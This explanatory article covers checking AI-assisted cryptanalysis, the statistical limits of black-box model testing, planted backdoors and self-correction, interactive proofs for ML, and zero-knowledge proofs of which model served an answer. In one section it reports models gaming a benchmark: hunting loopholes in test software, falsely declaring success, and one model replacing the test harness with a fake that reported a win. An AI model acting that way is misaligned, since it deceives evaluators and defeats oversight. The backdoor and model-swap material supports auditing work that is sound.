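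A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof, but it cannot check whether the theorem is the one that matters. The Lean theorem for the AES attack bounds the probability that a wrong key guess matches any given table entry by accident. The bound is 2^−200, assuming that wrong guesses produce random data. With 2^88 look-ups in a table of 2^89 entries, the expected number of accidental matches is at most 2^−23. But the theorem covers the complete 256-bit fingerprint, and the attack stores only 13 bytes of it. For those 13 bytes, the estimated rate of accidental matches is about 2^−12 per look-up, so the attack should produce around 2^76 of them and needs a further step to remove them.

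Nasr and Carlini explain this limit and base their estimate on measurements. Readers can still easily assume that a theorem proves more than it does. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* describes the Lean theorem as checking the formula behind the Möbius Bridge, but the theorem proves a different statement.

Lean could have caught the false claim in the security proof for KINDI. It would not necessarily have caught the problem with DAGS, another post-quantum candidate that models broke in the benchmark. The design of DAGS relies on three separate random functions, but its specification lets one hash function do all three jobs, which leaks secrets. A proof that assumes three independent functions could be correct without revealing the leak. People are exploring the use of language models to translate schemes into the input languages of proof tools, and *CrypFormBench* (2026) tests models on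 seven of these languages. If the translation is wrong, the tool may prove a true theorem about a different scheme.

So someone who knows the field still has to compare the theorem with the claim. Derbez and Jean, two of the three cryptographers behind the 2013 attack on AES, commented on an early draft of the new paper. Nasr and Carlini estimate that with an automatic way to check attacks like theirs, they could have produced the paper about ten times faster.

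### What a failed search should record

A null result depends heavily on what the model expected and what people told it to do. If Anthropic had stopped after its early AES runs and after the first HAWK worker rejected the key idea, it could have reported that a capable model had searched both schemes and found nothing.

The time spent on a search can also be misleading. In CryptanalysisBench, models given a full-strength scheme usually concluded that it was secure. Most then spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software, so a two-hour run could include much less than two hours of cryptanalysis. Opus 4.8 instead built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack and reported that it had failed.

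Other searches failed even though the model had identified the right kind of attack or been shown it. On a shortened version of the cipher SIMON, Opus 4.8 repeatedly identified the right kind of attack but went back each time to a SAT solver that did not finish. GLM-5.2 failed to break the encryption scheme RLCE-KEM even though the designer's analysis tool had shown it the message "Filtration attack can break the scheme".

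Neural networks have similar problems. A hand-tuned network using single pairs could distinguish the output of the cipher KATAN32 from random data after 51 of its 254 rounds, while an automated method reached 71. The earlier limit therefore came from the method, not the cipher. *Automatic differential cryptanalysis of symmetric ciphers* (Rossi, 2024) lists two obstacles to applying such networks to a new cipher automatically: choosing the network's settings and finding a good input difference.

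A report of a failed search should contain enough detail for readers to judge how likely the search was to succeed. It should give the exact version of the scheme, the attack model and what would have counted as a break. It should also name the model and its tools, reproduce the instructions word for word, and state the number of runs and the time and computing power they used. For each approach, it should describe how far the search got and why it ended. A proof that an approach cannot work is much more informative than a solver running out of time, and a refusal by the model does not count as a search. CIRG has asked AI labs for some of this information about their own failed searches.

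The report should also include a control, in which the same set-up searches comparable schemes with weaknesses that are known to the examiner but not available to the model. These could be planted, or published after the model's training data ended. Even a perfect score on a small control leaves some doubt. A tool with a detection rate of 74 percent would find ten out of ten weaknesses about one time in 20. At that rate, finding no weakness in a cipher would lower a 10 percent chance that it has one only to 2.8 percent.

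All of this assumes the report is true. In CryptanalysisBench, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 often marked a task as complete after submitting a key of all zeros or just declaring success. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the test and set up a fake one that reported a win, which the grading software accepted. Fresh keys and better isolation can expose a false claim of success. But if someone falsely claims that a particular model searched for sixteen hours and found nothing, there is no recovered key to test, so anyone who relies on that claim also has to check the evaluator.

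## Why testing a model's answers is not enough, and what randomised checks add

An AI model that passes its tests may still have faults, just as a cipher may be insecure even though no one has found an attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most current third-party evaluations rely on black-box access, which means the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to measure how a model behaves on average, but finding rare or deliberately hidden faults requires other methods.

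### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and an evaluator tests n inputs picked independently at random. The model passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 10,000, this probability is 5 percent when p is about 0.03 percent, and lower when p is higher. If the model passes all 10,000 tests, the evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. This bound is approximately 3/n.

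Many test sets for harmful behaviour are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight, the largest with 2,100 prompts. The table includes two of the others, StrongREJECT and AdvBench. Its last column gives the chance that a model failing once in 1,000 inputs would still show no failures.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate |
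|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 73.1% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 59.4% |
| 2,100 (largest set reviewed) | 0.14% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

Even a failure rate of 0.03 percent would mean 300,000 failures in a billion requests. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a billion would take about three billion tests with no failures. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about ordinary software in 1993, in work that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites.

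A published zero may also be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how developers report such results. One OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic figure was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini was based on 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these numbers can simply replace n in the formula, because it assumes independent tests. A bare "0%" may even be rounded.

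The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. An evaluator who asks a model ten thousand everyday questions in English learns little about how it responds in another language, or to someone trying to make it misbehave. In an extreme case, a model might fail only when a prompt contains a particular string of 32 hexadecimal digits, which is one of 2^128 possible strings. An evaluator who had tried a billion random strings every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 780 billion of finding it, but anyone who knew the string could trigger the failure at will.

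A backdoor is a fault that someone has deliberately planted in a model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is 90 percent accurate on ordinary returns, but its seller knows how to get any fraudulent return approved with a tiny change, such as abbreviating the street address differently. The seller could charge tax evaders for this, and the authority's accuracy tests would look normal. Examining the model's internals might not help either, because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard hardness assumptions, no efficient inspection can find some of the backdoors that a dishonest developer can plant.

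### Correcting an answer without finding the fault

A user may be able to make a fault harmless without finding it. The computer scientist Or Zamir compares this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from work that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in the early 1990s. They considered a program that computes a function correctly on most inputs but not all. If the function is linear, then f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and so

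f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Instead of asking the program for f(x), the user picks a random r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts.

Suppose a program computes f(x) = 7x, with arithmetic that wraps around at 101, and is wrong only at x = 20, where the right answer is 39. A user who needs f(20) can pick a random number r and subtract f(r) from f(20 + r). If r is 50, the program correctly returns 86 for f(70) and 47 for f(50), and 86 − 47 = 39. The method fails only if r is 0 or 20, because one of the two calls then uses the faulty input. The chance of picking one of those two values out of 101 is about 2 percent.

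The same reasoning works for any program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, wherever those inputs are. Since r is random, x + r is equally likely to be any input, even if an attacker chose x. Each call therefore has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the result is wrong with probability at most 2 percent. The user can repeat the procedure 15 times with fresh random numbers and take the majority answer. That answer is wrong only if at least eight of the 15 runs are wrong, which happens less than twice in ten billion.

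*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes how a program that is right on most inputs can be turned into one that is right on every input with high probability, using only black-box access. The program must behave as a fixed function, because if it stored earlier calls, it could detect that two of them were related and adjust its answers.

Random testing can show that a program's error rate is low enough for this method to work. Suppose a program for a linear function passes 10,000 tests on uniformly random inputs, which gives 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 0.03 percent. If so, one trial of the method fails with probability at most 0.06 percent, and a majority of three trials fails about once in a million. This holds for every input, including those the tests were very unlikely to reach. The tests need a source of right answers, but Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also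 designed self-tests that check such programs without one. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that the matching method can correct a program that passes its self-test.

The idea extends to polynomials. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describe how to correct a polynomial of degree d in many variables, again with wrap-around arithmetic. The user draws a random line through x and asks for the values at d + 1 other points on it. Along the line, the function is a polynomial in one variable, so these values determine its value at x. For a quadratic, if p(1), p(2) and p(3) are the values at three evenly spaced points, the value at x is

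p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3).

Each of the three points is uniformly random by itself. If the program is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three values are right at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random points and taking the majority answer makes an error increasingly unlikely.

Someone first has to find an identity that links the answer at x to answers at random points. *Learning Randomized Reductions* describes a method that automates this search. The method runs a program on random values, fits possible identities to the results and formally verifies the ones it finds.

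### From exact functions to trained models

No exact formula defines the right answers for a trained model, because they come from data about the world. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that correction can still work if those answers lie close to a function with a known structure. Their method makes no assumption about how the seller built the model. The model must be accurate on average, but the buyer can check that with a modest number of labelled examples. The attacker may choose the model and the input under attack, but not the data that define the right answers.

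One of their results covers answers that are nearly a linear function of n numerical inputs. The original trick fails here because real inputs lie in a bounded region. The point x + r may fall outside that region, where nobody knows how the model behaves, and even inside it the point may not be random enough. The researchers instead choose two points on a straight line with x so that each point by itself is uniformly random over the region. They query the model at both points, extend the line through its two answers to x, and take the median of the resulting estimates over many repetitions.

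The method has to favour points far from x. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on x, only a fraction 2^−100 of the volume lies within half the radius of x. A point picked evenly along a radius would land in that region half the time, and an attacker could corrupt the whole region without affecting the model's measured accuracy.

The number of calls to the model does not grow with n, and the basic method needs no new labelled data, whereas learning a linear model from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. But extending a line magnifies small errors by a factor of roughly n. For n = 1,000, the proof guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the model is within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. A refined version magnifies errors less and removes any systematic bias, provided that the noise in the true data is not malicious. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is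 about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants. This is 16 million for a quadratic with n = 1,000, and few trained models are accurate enough for the method to work with errors magnified that much.

A different technique works when each input consists of n yes-or-no values, or bits. Any function of these bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether the number of "yes" values among certain bits is odd or even. The technique assumes that every parity in the true function has either zero weight or a substantial one. An attacker who changes only a few of the model's answers cannot hide a substantial weight, so the buyer can find the important parities by querying the suspect model. The buyer then estimates their weights from trusted data to build a new model that does not depend on the attacker's choices. This works for shallow decision trees, for example, if all inputs are equally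 likely.

The corrected answer may still be wrong on a particular input. But the proofs show that it is essentially the same whichever accurate model the seller supplied, so the seller cannot choose which inputs get wrong answers.

Language models do not meet these conditions. Prompts are not spread evenly over a region with a simple shape, and a random string of words is unlike the prompts used to measure a model's accuracy. No one knows a formula that combines the right answers to several random prompts into the right answer to another prompt. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful property of this kind.

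In a 2025 talk to a reading group on machine learning and cryptography at MIT, Noah Golowich described how he and two co-authors generated a response to one prompt from a linear combination of a model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. This may reveal a structure that a corrector could use. But a corrector needs a relation that the right answers satisfy, and the finding is about a regularity in what models produce, which a model with a backdoor might share.

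Other defences require less structure and give weaker guarantees. Randomised smoothing makes many small random changes to an input and takes the model's most common answer. This removes a fault confined to one point, but an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Consensus sampling, presented in another talk to the MIT group, uses the probabilities that several models assign to possible outputs and gives no answer if the models agree too little. Its risk is comparable to the average risk of the safest few models, even if nobody knows which ones those are. It offers no protection if all the models are unsafe.

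### Checking that a model is close to the best

A buyer may also want to know whether a model is as good as it should be. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80 percent accuracy. The buyer can check that figure to within two percentage points using about 1,500 fresh examples. It is harder to tell whether 80 percent is impressive, because the data may be so noisy that no model could do better, or a competent seller might have reached 95 percent.

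*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) treats the seller as a prover and the buyer as a verifier. The seller proposes a rule for predicting labels (a hypothesis) and must convince the buyer that the rule's error rate is close to the lowest possible within an agreed class of rules. The protocol must be complete, and it must be sound even against a seller with unlimited computing power. It is worthwhile only if the buyer needs less data, or cheaper data, to check the rule than to learn a good one alone.

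The hard part is showing that no rule in the class does much better. Suppose the class consists of medical tests that call a patient ill if a blood marker is above some cutoff. The seller proposes a cutoff of 50, which is wrong for 16 percent of patients, and reports that 8 percent of all patients are ill with a marker below 50 and 8 percent are healthy with a marker above 50. A cutoff of 50 or higher misses all the ill patients with markers below 50, while a lower cutoff wrongly flags all the healthy patients with markers above 50. Every cutoff is therefore wrong for at least 8 percent of patients, so the seller's error rate is at most twice the best. The buyer only has to check the two 8 percent figures on a fresh sample of patients.

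A single cutoff takes few examples to learn, so verifying it instead saves little. The saving appears when the rule has a separate cutoff for each of d groups of patients. Learning all the cutoffs takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. To verify them, the seller states how common each kind of error is in each group, and the buyer tests whether fresh data match the whole list at once. Known statistical tests can do this with about √d examples. For 10,000 groups, that means on the order of 100 examples to verify the cutoffs and 10,000 to learn them, ignoring constants and the effect of the required precision. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues also proved that learning without help still takes about d examples even when twice the best error rate is acceptable, so this looser standard does not explain the saving.

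Shafer's slides include a later proof that the buyer always needs at least roughly √d examples, where d measures the complexity of the class. The 2020 paper also constructs a class for which verifying that a rule is near-optimal takes about as many examples as learning one.

A buyer can also verify a result with more limited access to data than the seller has. Suppose the seller can obtain the label of any input it chooses, while the buyer sees only random examples. For functions that are sums of a few parities, the buyer can ask the seller to label chosen inputs, including some whose labels the buyer already knows. The seller cannot tell which these are, so it risks being caught if it lies. If, as cryptographers assume, such functions are hard to learn from noisy random examples alone, the buyer can check a result it could not have found efficiently on its own. *On the Power of Interactive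 Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends verification to further classes of Boolean functions, but these are far simpler than language models.

These protocols check the quality of the result. A proof about a model's computation can show that the seller ran the promised training program, but that program may have used poor data or produced a bad model.

Similar methods can reduce the number of cases an auditor has to evaluate. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) considers a developer who claims a certain average score on a test that needs costly human judgement. If the auditor wants to catch a discrepancy of size g, the developer evaluates about 1/g² cases and the auditor only about 1/g. For a discrepancy of one percentage point, that is about 10,000 cases for the developer and 100 for the auditor, again ignoring constants.

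An auditor can do better still with two competing provers, if one of them is honest. In research presented to the MIT group, a method called refereed learning lets the auditor choose the better of two models while looking at only one true answer. With only one prover, the auditor would need the true answers for almost all possible inputs to match that precision.

None of these protocols rules out a backdoor, because they verify an average, and a fault on one input in 2^128 has no measurable effect on that average. A buyer worried about planted faults would still need a method such as self-correction, where the data allow it.

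### How far the worst case matters

Proofs about undetectable faults assume a skilled and dishonest developer. Many failures of ordinary models were not planted by anyone, and they may leave traces that make them easier to predict. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. From a small test, they could forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries. Their method works when some test queries come close to causing the failure, which may not happen if a backdoor responds only to one secret string.

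Some planted faults have no cryptographic protection. An outsider who can slip examples into a model's training data may teach it to misbehave whenever a prompt meets a secret condition. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the attacker cannot make such a condition both easy to install and infeasible to reconstruct. The attack fails unless the model can learn the condition by training on labelled examples. If it can, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the condition too.

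Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Neither was better than chance when finding the secret meant solving a problem closely related to learning with errors (LWE).

The proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights and enough examples that trigger the fault. It gives no way to obtain those examples, which is the hard part if the trigger is rare. It also excludes faults that someone writes directly into the weights or introduces by manipulating the random numbers used in training. The result is therefore more reassuring about outsiders who tamper with data than about a dishonest developer, who controls the whole process.

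Many researchers conclude that auditors need more than black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues that makes this case in its title. Greg Gluch told the MIT group about a proof that black-box filters for harmful content cannot be enough to align an AI system, and argued from it that auditors need access to the weights. With the weights, an auditor can look for the causes of a model's behaviour as well as observe the behaviour itself, and can attempt the kind of reconstruction that Kaneko describes. But for some training methods, the 2022 theorem limits what inspection can achieve even when the auditor has the weights and the training data.

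Controlling how a model is trained can help where inspecting the finished model fails. Alam and Saalmann describe a scheme in which an independent party supplies the random numbers and the developer uses a SNARK to prove that it followed the agreed training procedure. This would prevent the developer from altering the weights afterwards or choosing convenient random numbers. It would not reveal poisoned training data, because a run that follows the procedure on bad data still produces a valid proof. The auditor would also need records of where the data came from.

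## Proving which model produced an answer

An auditor's tests help customers only if the provider then serves the model the auditor tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider might save money instead: answer with a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights less precisely, skip layers, shorten the context, or reuse an old answer from a similar request. If a provider does this only occasionally, nobody can tell from the text of the answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds the case of an attacker who tampers with answers on their way to the user. A cryptographic proof can expose such substitutions without revealing the weights.

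### Commit, run, prove, verify

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual protocol. The provider publishes the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and a commitment to its weights. It runs the model on the user's prompt x, returns the answer y, and computes a proof that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces y from x in this architecture. The user runs a verifier on the architecture, the commitment, x, y and the proof, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The user doesn't need the weights or a GPU to run it.

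How much the user learns from this depends on where the commitment came from. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and recompute the commitment. If they are secret, users must trust the provider's claim that a commitment belongs to the named model. They can still establish that today's answer and last month's came from the same weights.

For this to be practical, verification must take far less computation than running the model. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and checking such a product is much faster than computing it.

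### Checking a matrix product

Suppose the provider claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are n-by-n matrices. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed checking this by picking a column r of n random numbers and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two always agree, because A(Br) = (AB)r = Cr.

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider claims a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (2, 3) and arithmetic that wraps around at 101, Br = (28, 38) and A(Br) = (104, 236), which wraps to (3, 34). But Cr = (104, 239), which wraps to (3, 37), so the claim fails the check. The check would miss this error only if the second number in r were 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance for a random r.

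The same bound holds for any false claim. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a row (d₁, …, dₙ) with at least one nonzero entry, say dⱼ. The check passes only if d₁r₁ + … + dₙrₙ = 0. Exactly one value of rⱼ makes this true, whatever the other random numbers are, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of values in the number system F. With 2^61 values, that is less than one in a quintillion. The verifier must pick r after the provider has fixed C, since a provider that knew r could choose a false C that passes.

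Multiplying the matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, or about 69 billion for n = 4,096. The check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3n² multiplications, or about 50 million, fewer by a factor of n/3 ≈ 1,365.

### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, including the one that contains the secret weights. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced around 1990, avoids this. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of 0s and 1s, and the verifier evaluates the polynomial only once.

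Take g(a, b) = 2ab + 3a + b, again wrapping at 101. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the prover claims a sum of 10. The prover first adds g(a, 0) and g(a, 1) and sends the result, 8a + 1. The verifier checks that this formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 10 (1 + 9). The verifier then picks a random value for a, say 5, where the formula gives 41. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41, and sends g(5, b) = 11b + 15. The verifier checks that 15 + 26 = 41 and picks b = 7, where this formula gives 92. Last, the verifier computes g(5, 7) directly and also gets 92.

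A prover who claimed a sum of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first round, because the true one adds up to 10. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula agrees with the true one at the verifier's random a with probability at most 1/101. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false value in the next round, and the direct computation at the end exposes it unless the prover is lucky again. Over both rounds, the false claim passes with probability at most 2/101.

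To apply this to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, write each row and column number as 12 bits. Each matrix is then a table with one value for every setting of 24 bits, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable matches that table. If C differs from AB in even one entry, their polynomials agree at a random point with probability at most 24/|F|, so the verifier needs to check only one random point. The value of AB's polynomial at that point is a sum of 4,096 products, one for each setting of 12 bits, so the sum-check takes 12 rounds. In each round the prover sends a quadratic formula, which takes three numbers to describe. It sends 36 numbers in all, while the three matrices contain 50 million.

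At the end, the verifier needs one value of A's polynomial and one of B's. If B holds the weights, the provider supplies B's value with a proof that it is consistent with the commitment. A holds the output of the previous layer, so the claim about A becomes the starting point for checking that layer. This continues back to the prompt, which the user knows. Researchers call this layered method GKR, after Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* describes a GKR-based toolkit for machine learning.

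Two additions turn this into a proof that a provider can attach to an answer. The provider masks its messages with random numbers, because unmasked messages would leak information about the weights. It also uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, computing each of the verifier's challenges by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't need to send any.

### Rounding, softmax and sampling

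Sum-check handles addition and multiplication of whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Language models also use fractions and functions that no simple polynomial describes. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies both as main sources of extra computation, extra memory use and lost precision.

Proof systems usually store fractions as whole numbers. If 16 stands for 1, then 2.5 becomes 40 and 1.5625 becomes 25. Their product is 1,000, which the system must divide by 16 to return to the original scale. The provider rounds down to 62 and proves that 1,000 = 16 × 62 + 8. It must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. Without that second proof, it could claim a result of 50, since 1,000 = 16 × 50 + 200. Proving a large model's answer requires an enormous number of these range checks.

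Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, uses exponentials and division. The provider can prove that each exponential's input and output appear together in a public table, rather than proving the calculation step by step. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries, one for each 16-bit input.

A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. A provider that chose the random numbers could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked, and could still prove that the model produced that answer. The protocol therefore has to fix the random numbers with a public seed committed in advance, or require the model to pick the highest-scoring token every time.

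Real services also compute with floating-point numbers, which round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even when they always take the highest-scoring token. The proof uses a whole-number version of the model, which therefore differs slightly from the one that served the answer. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the two versions may choose differently, and an honest provider then cannot prove its own answer. Song adds that this failure leaks a little information about the hidden computation.

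### FlashProve

Anthropic released its prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, so about 17 billion parameters are active for each token. The proof covers the active parameters and the selection of blocks, but hides which blocks were used.

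The table combines figures from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese summary of the technical report. The team used one H100 data-centre GPU and 24 processor cores.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving one request alone | 58 seconds |
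| Proving 24 requests together | 223 seconds |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Verifying a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Longest context | 1,024 tokens |

Anthropic's headline speed of about 110 tokens a second counts every token in the context, including the prompt (24 × 1,024 / 223 ≈ 110). In the main test, each proof confirmed the model's highest-scoring choice for only one output token, the first after the prompt. In another test, each proof covered every token of the reply. This did not take measurably longer, and the speed counting only reply tokens was about 39 a second.

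Anthropic reports that proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The baseline is eight H100s running an 8-bit version of the model, and the comparison covers only prefill, when the model reads a whole text at once. Generating a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the ratio should be lower for long replies.

A context of 1,024 tokens holds roughly 750 English words, too few for most agent work and many ordinary conversations. The tests also used a whole-number version of the model that always takes the highest-scoring token, while commercial services often sample. Because proving is slow, FlashProve returns the answer before proving it on separate hardware. As 孙 notes, a user may therefore act on a malicious answer before discovering that its proof is missing or invalid, and nobody can take back information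 that an answer has leaked.

Claude helped build the system. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Lean has checked that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that a slow reference verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, and people have to compare them by hand.

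The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it can't mislead users, because a correct verifier would still reject a false claim, but a bug in the masking could reveal something about the provider's weights.

### Earlier and rival systems

Two years earlier, these proofs worked only for much smaller models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of GPT-2 in about 25 seconds. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) criticise it for covering only one token. Their own system combines sum-check with table lookups and covers every generated token. Once the whole text is fixed, the proof can check all its positions together instead of re-enacting the generation one token at a time.

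| System | Model | Speed of proving | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run | 2.4 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | 17.7 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds |

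In the last two rows, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf on the same model, but part of the gap comes from the hardware, because VerInf ran on a small desktop machine. VerInf's proof was also about 5,000 times as large as FlashProve's, at 93.6 GB.

Other groups have focused on making large models easier to prove. Wang proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, so the prover never has to hold the whole model in memory. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converts a DeepSeek model into a form a SNARK can handle, but it runs on ordinary processors and is slow. FlashProve's closest rival in speed may be Attestable, a commercial system from August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives its published speed as 53 tokens a second on one H100, for a model with 31 billion parameters and a context of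 about 16,000 tokens. That context would be far more useful than FlashProve's, but the company has released nothing outsiders can run to check the figures.

### Checking part of the computation

A provider can avoid most of the computation of a full proof by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value of a run, then reveals a few at random, along with the weights that connect them. The verifier recomputes only those steps. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof, but the evidence was about 3.4 MB and exposes some of the weights. The method assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different intermediate values. A single check may miss cheating, so the method suits an auditor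 who can repeat it many times.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from methods for running a model on a prompt that the provider cannot read. Its checks are about 15 times faster than zero-knowledge proofs on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but the guarantees are again weaker.

FlashProve-Next, which the independent researcher Song published the same month as FlashProve, tries to avoid the whole-number stand-in. The provider records the real floating-point run and proves a random selection of its steps, with a small allowance for rounding. At the default setting, the proof draws 105 samples from each of three groups of steps. If at least half of the work in a group is wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss it is at most 2^−105. Even a provider that made 2^64 attempts would have only about a 2^−41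 chance of escaping detection.

However, a provider that cheats on slightly less than half of the work can pass every time. Song argues that realistic cheats are cruder, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes the entire run wrong. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much proving. The system has also been tested less at scale. Its main complete proof was for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet shown that this version is zero-knowledge.

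### Proving a random sample of answers

Another way to save computation is to prove only some answers in full. Suppose the provider used the wrong model for 500 answers and must prove a random 1 percent of all its answers. Each of the 500 has a 0.99 probability of not being selected, so the probability that none is selected is 0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066. The provider therefore has a 99.3 percent chance of being caught.

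| Share of answers proved | Extra GPU time at 70 to 95 times | Chance of catching 50 swaps | 500 swaps | 5,000 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700–950% | 99.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 70–95% | 39.5% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 7–9.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |

At FlashProve's current cost, proving even 1 percent of answers nearly doubles the provider's GPU bill. A large service could reasonably prove one answer in a thousand, which would reveal a policy of routing thousands of requests to a cheaper model. A user who cares about one particular answer gets almost no protection from this sampling and should ask for a proof of that answer.

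The calculation assumes that the provider fixes all its answers before anyone draws the sample. A provider that knew the selection in advance could use the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. To rule this out, the provider can publish a single hash, say each evening, that commits it to every prompt and answer from that day. Users check that the hash covers the answers they received, and a public lottery then selects the sample.

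A missing proof has to count as a failure, or the provider could refuse to prove answers from a swapped model. But if rounding sometimes prevents honest runs from producing a proof, a cheating provider can blame its own missing proofs on rounding.

### Uses in audits

A provider can show that the tested model is the deployed one by attaching proofs to its answers both during the evaluation and when it serves customers. If both sets of proofs match the same commitment, the weights are the same. The provider would need a new commitment for every update, so it could no longer change the weights without anyone noticing.

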